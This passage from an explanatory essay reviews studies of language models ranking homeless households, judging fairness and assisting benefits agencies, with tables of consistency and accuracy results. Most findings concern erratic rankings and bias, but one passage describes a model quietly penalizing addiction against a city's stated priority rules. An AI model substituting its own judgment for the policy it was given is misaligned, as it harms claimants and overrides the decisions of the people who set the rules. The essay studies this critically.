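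Pokharel and his coauthors conclude that the models behaved much like lay people, but they compare general patterns and report no rate of agreement on individual choices. The resemblance is also incomplete, since predicting the outcomes first shifted some people but not the models. More importantly, people divided into two sizable groups, whereas a city that bought one model would apply one principle to everyone.

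The experiment also provides little evidence about blame, because the profiles did not explain how a household had become homeless. It concerns the choice between helping those in greatest need and helping those who will do best with help.

### Ranking real households

For the second test, Pokharel and his coauthors used assessments that St. Louis had collected from 2021 to 2024. A model compared households two at a time and chose which of the two should get transitional housing. The researchers sampled about 40 percent of the possible pairs, combined the choices into a complete ranking, and repeated the process. To keep the records private, they used two small models that could run on their own computers, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and a DeepSeek model with 7 billion.

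The table compares the rankings using a correlation that is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. Cells with two figures show one from each run.

| Rankings compared | Single adults | Families | Young people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, first and second run | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| DeepSeek, first and second run | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Llama and VI-SPDAT | −0.18, −0.19 | −0.07, −0.20 | −0.15, −0.16 |
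| DeepSeek and VI-SPDAT | 0.12, 0.07 | 0.22, 0.17 | 0.06, 0.04 |

A family near the top of one list could easily be near the bottom of the next, although nothing about the family had changed. Neither model came close to reproducing the official order. Correlations between the models' rankings and a second official score, based on medical frailty, were also near zero.

The disagreement with the VI-SPDAT is partly due to the instructions. The prompt asked which household to prioritize but did not tell the model to choose the more vulnerable one. A model could produce a negative correlation by following a coherent principle, such as favoring households likely to do well, but this would not explain why the same model gave inconsistent answers.

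The researchers then checked how well each ranking predicted who had received intensive housing support. The table uses the same kind of score as the Afghan comparison of methods for finding the poorest households, in which random guessing would score 0.5.

| Ranking | Single adults | Families | Young people |
|---|---|---|---|
| VI-SPDAT | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Llama | 0.62, 0.62 | 0.52, 0.54 | 0.51, 0.53 |
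| DeepSeek | 0.52, 0.51 | 0.51, 0.54 | 0.54, 0.51 |

The official score predicted caseworkers' decisions moderately well for single adults and hardly at all for the other groups. The language models did no better overall. Many decisions depend on which homes are empty, so no ranking could predict them perfectly. Caseworkers also use discretion, sometimes because they can see who would benefit.

The researchers found little consistency in which answers most influenced the rankings. Having been in jail more than ten times moved single adults in opposite directions in a Llama ranking and a DeepSeek ranking. Unanswered questions also had a strong influence. Such rankings are too erratic to encode the public's view of criminal records, or any other stable view. Homeless people ranked this way would face something closer to a lottery, though it would look like an assessment.

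### Consistent answers can still be unfair

Both ranking models date from 2024, and their weakness is poor evidence about current ones. The 2026 follow-up by Pokharel and colleagues tested versions of Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek on homeless households and emergency patients, and separated two kinds of consistency. The first concerns contradictions within one run. If a model prefers household A to B, B to C, and C to A, no ranking can satisfy all three choices. The measure is:

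consistency within a run = 1 − (circular triples found ÷ most circular triples possible)

Five households form ten triples, of which at most five can be circular. One circular triple would therefore give a score of 0.8. The second measure compares the rankings from two runs:

agreement between runs = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) ÷ all pairs

If two runs order seven of the ten pairs the same way and three differently, the score is 0.4. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. For example, a program that shuffled the households at the start of each run and then kept to that order would have no internal contradictions, but it would produce a new ranking each run. In the tests, Llama always had the fewest internal contradictions and Qwen gave the most repeatable rankings.

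As Pokharel and his coauthors acknowledge, neither measure can detect a perfectly consistent bias. Lukk's models very consistently penalized people who had caused their own need. Making models more consistent would protect claimants from arbitrary rankings, but it could also make a penalty harder to escape.

### Accepting an unequal share

*Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models share people's wider sense of fairness by putting the same questions to the models and to 150 people. In a typical case, four pirates divide ten items. The participant values the whole treasure at $236, receives a trophy and a jacket worth $73 to him, and says whether this is acceptable. His share is proportional because it is worth at least a quarter of the total, or $59, but he may still envy another pirate whose bundle he values more.

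The models matched individual people's answers between 55 and 67 percent of the time, which is not a close match because most of the questions had two possible answers. GPT-5.6-Terra, which is newer than any model in Lukk's test, scored 61 percent, below the much smaller Phi-4. Agreement was highest when a share was very large or very small, cases in which people also agreed with each other.

Most models demanded more than people did. When participants saw only their own share and it met one of three moderate standards of fairness, people accepted it 80 percent of the time and GPT-5.6-Terra accepted it 33 percent of the time. When both sides could gain from a swap, people swapped less than half the time, while every model swapped more than 80 percent of the time. Many people gave up something to help another pirate, but most models never did.

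Other studies have found similar differences when models divide goods among other people. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, by Hosseini and Khanna, reports that the models' divisions do not match human preferences. *Fairness Perceptions of Large Language Models*, by Cookson, Ebadian and Shah, reports that several models told to be fair tended to raise total welfare rather than spread benefits equally.

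These results do not contradict Lukk's. The pirates have no history and no special need, so nobody can judge whether one of them is to blame for his situation. A model may have learned how the public reacts to a drinker who loses his job without learning that the public will accept a rough division. FairFund-Bench therefore does not establish that models are good substitutes for public opinion in general.

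Han and colleagues also trained two models on the human answers. One improved on some questions mainly by repeating the most common answer, and the other became much worse on questions about swapping. Larger sets of human answers might help, but a single yes or no still cannot represent a divided public.

### From the laboratory to the benefits office

Lukk gave his models no eligibility rules, whereas an agency would normally give a model such rules and ask whether a claimant meets them. Sympathy can have little effect on whether a claimant meets an income limit, but it can have much more on whether a claimant had "good cause" for missing an appointment. A model that favors blameless claimants could accept a car accident as good cause and reject a car breakdown after months of skipped maintenance, even if the law did not distinguish between them.

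American agencies are using more AI in this work. Blake reports in *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* that Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia have invested in AI that analyzes food-aid cases and flags possible problems, but she does not specify whether it uses language models. States have a strong financial reason to buy such systems, because most states with payment error rates of 6 percent or more will eventually have to pay 5 to 15 percent of benefit costs. The national error rate, which includes underpayments, was 10.62 percent in the 2025 fiscal year. Most errors are unintentional.

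*State Governments Turn to AI to Do the Grunt Work* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes state governments running unemployment claims through AI. Officials at the Department of Veterans Affairs say AI will not replace the people who process claims (Robles, 2026, *AI won't replace human claims processors, VA officials say*). A member of Congress told them that some employees had reported incorrect information from the technology. Neither source establishes that a language model decides who receives a benefit.

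Staff may also use chatbots that their agency hasn't officially adopted. Pokharel and colleagues cite a 2024 Guardian report that a child protection worker in the Australian state of Victoria used ChatGPT in a court case, and that the authorities then ordered a ban. An agency that tests only the software it has bought would miss this kind of use.

Agencies could adapt Lukk's method by taking real case files, changing the reason for a person's need while keeping every legally relevant fact the same, and checking whether the model's recommendation changes. The right result depends on the law, since a model that ignored blame would misapply the Dutch unemployment rules.

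### Should a model copy the public?

The best argument for matching public opinion is that taxpayers pay for benefits and have a right to influence who gets them. Programs that offend most people's sense of fairness may also lose support, which would hurt claimants. On this view, a model that gives less to people who caused their own problems is doing roughly what voters want.

Lukk rejects this conclusion. He measures how closely models follow human judgments but warns against treating a high score as a sign of justice, and he is particularly worried about models that penalize people for stigmatized needs. For example, if a city's rules for homelessness services give people priority because of addiction, but its language model gives them less for the same reason, the model could reverse the policy without anyone voting for the change.

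It is also unclear whether a model should copy the public's first judgments or its informed ones. Participants in Kube's study favored different households after seeing risk predictions, and support for Medicaid work requirements fell by about half after pollsters told supporters more about the people affected. A model trained on ordinary writing may reproduce first reactions that many people would revise if they knew more.

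In *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use*, Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025) raise the further difficulty that most members of the public do not claim benefits. They surveyed 3,249 people in the United States and Britain about AI that would decide claims faster but wrongly reject more people. They asked about speed and accuracy rather than who deserves help, so their surveys are more relevant to whose opinion should count than to which cues a model should use.

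In the first survey, 987 Americans compared an AI system with public servants who took eight weeks. On average, they would accept 2.4 percentage points more false rejections for each week saved. In Britain the figure was 5 points. People claiming benefits were less willing than others to use AI, by 5.9 points on a 100-point scale in the United States and 5.7 in Britain.

These differences are modest, but averaging hides them. Claimants made up about a fifth of the American sample, so with a gap of 5.9 points between the groups, the overall average would be about 1.2 points from non-claimants' views and 4.7 points from claimants' views. An agency that followed the average would mostly be following the views of people who do not depend on its decisions.

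Non-claimants cannot easily correct for this by imagining claimants' views. Dong and colleagues asked non-claimants to answer as claimants would, and the non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness to use AI by 6.4 points in the United States and 4.2 in Britain. The British participants did so even though they could earn money for accurate guesses, and knowing a claimant or having claimed other benefits did not clearly help. British claimants guessed non-claimants' views almost exactly.

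A third survey, in which 800 Americans chose between two AI systems, complicates this result. Claimants gave about half as much weight to speed as non-claimants did, but also slightly less weight to accuracy, so the surveys do not show that claimants simply care more about mistakes. Claimants also do not always understand the other group better. They underestimated how much accuracy mattered to non-claimants by 8 points, while non-claimants misjudged its importance to claimants by 4.9 points.

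Claimants have a good case for extra influence over how many wrongful refusals are acceptable, because they bear the consequences. The case for letting them alone decide who gets priority is weaker, since other people pay for the benefits and future claimants have interests too. In *Local Justice and the Algorithmic Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources*, Das (2022) recommends drawing on the philosophy of local justice, which studies how particular institutions share out scarce goods. Homelessness services usually put the most vulnerable first, while hospitals often favor the patients whom treatment will help most. A single model of public opinion would hide these differences, though existing practices can also be unfair.

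Dong and his coauthors want potential claimants to help design welfare AI. Involving them could reveal problems that officials and taxpayers overlook, such as a form that many people misunderstand. But it might not remove lay ideas about who deserves help, because claimants hold many of them too, as the unemployed respondents in van Oorschot's survey did.
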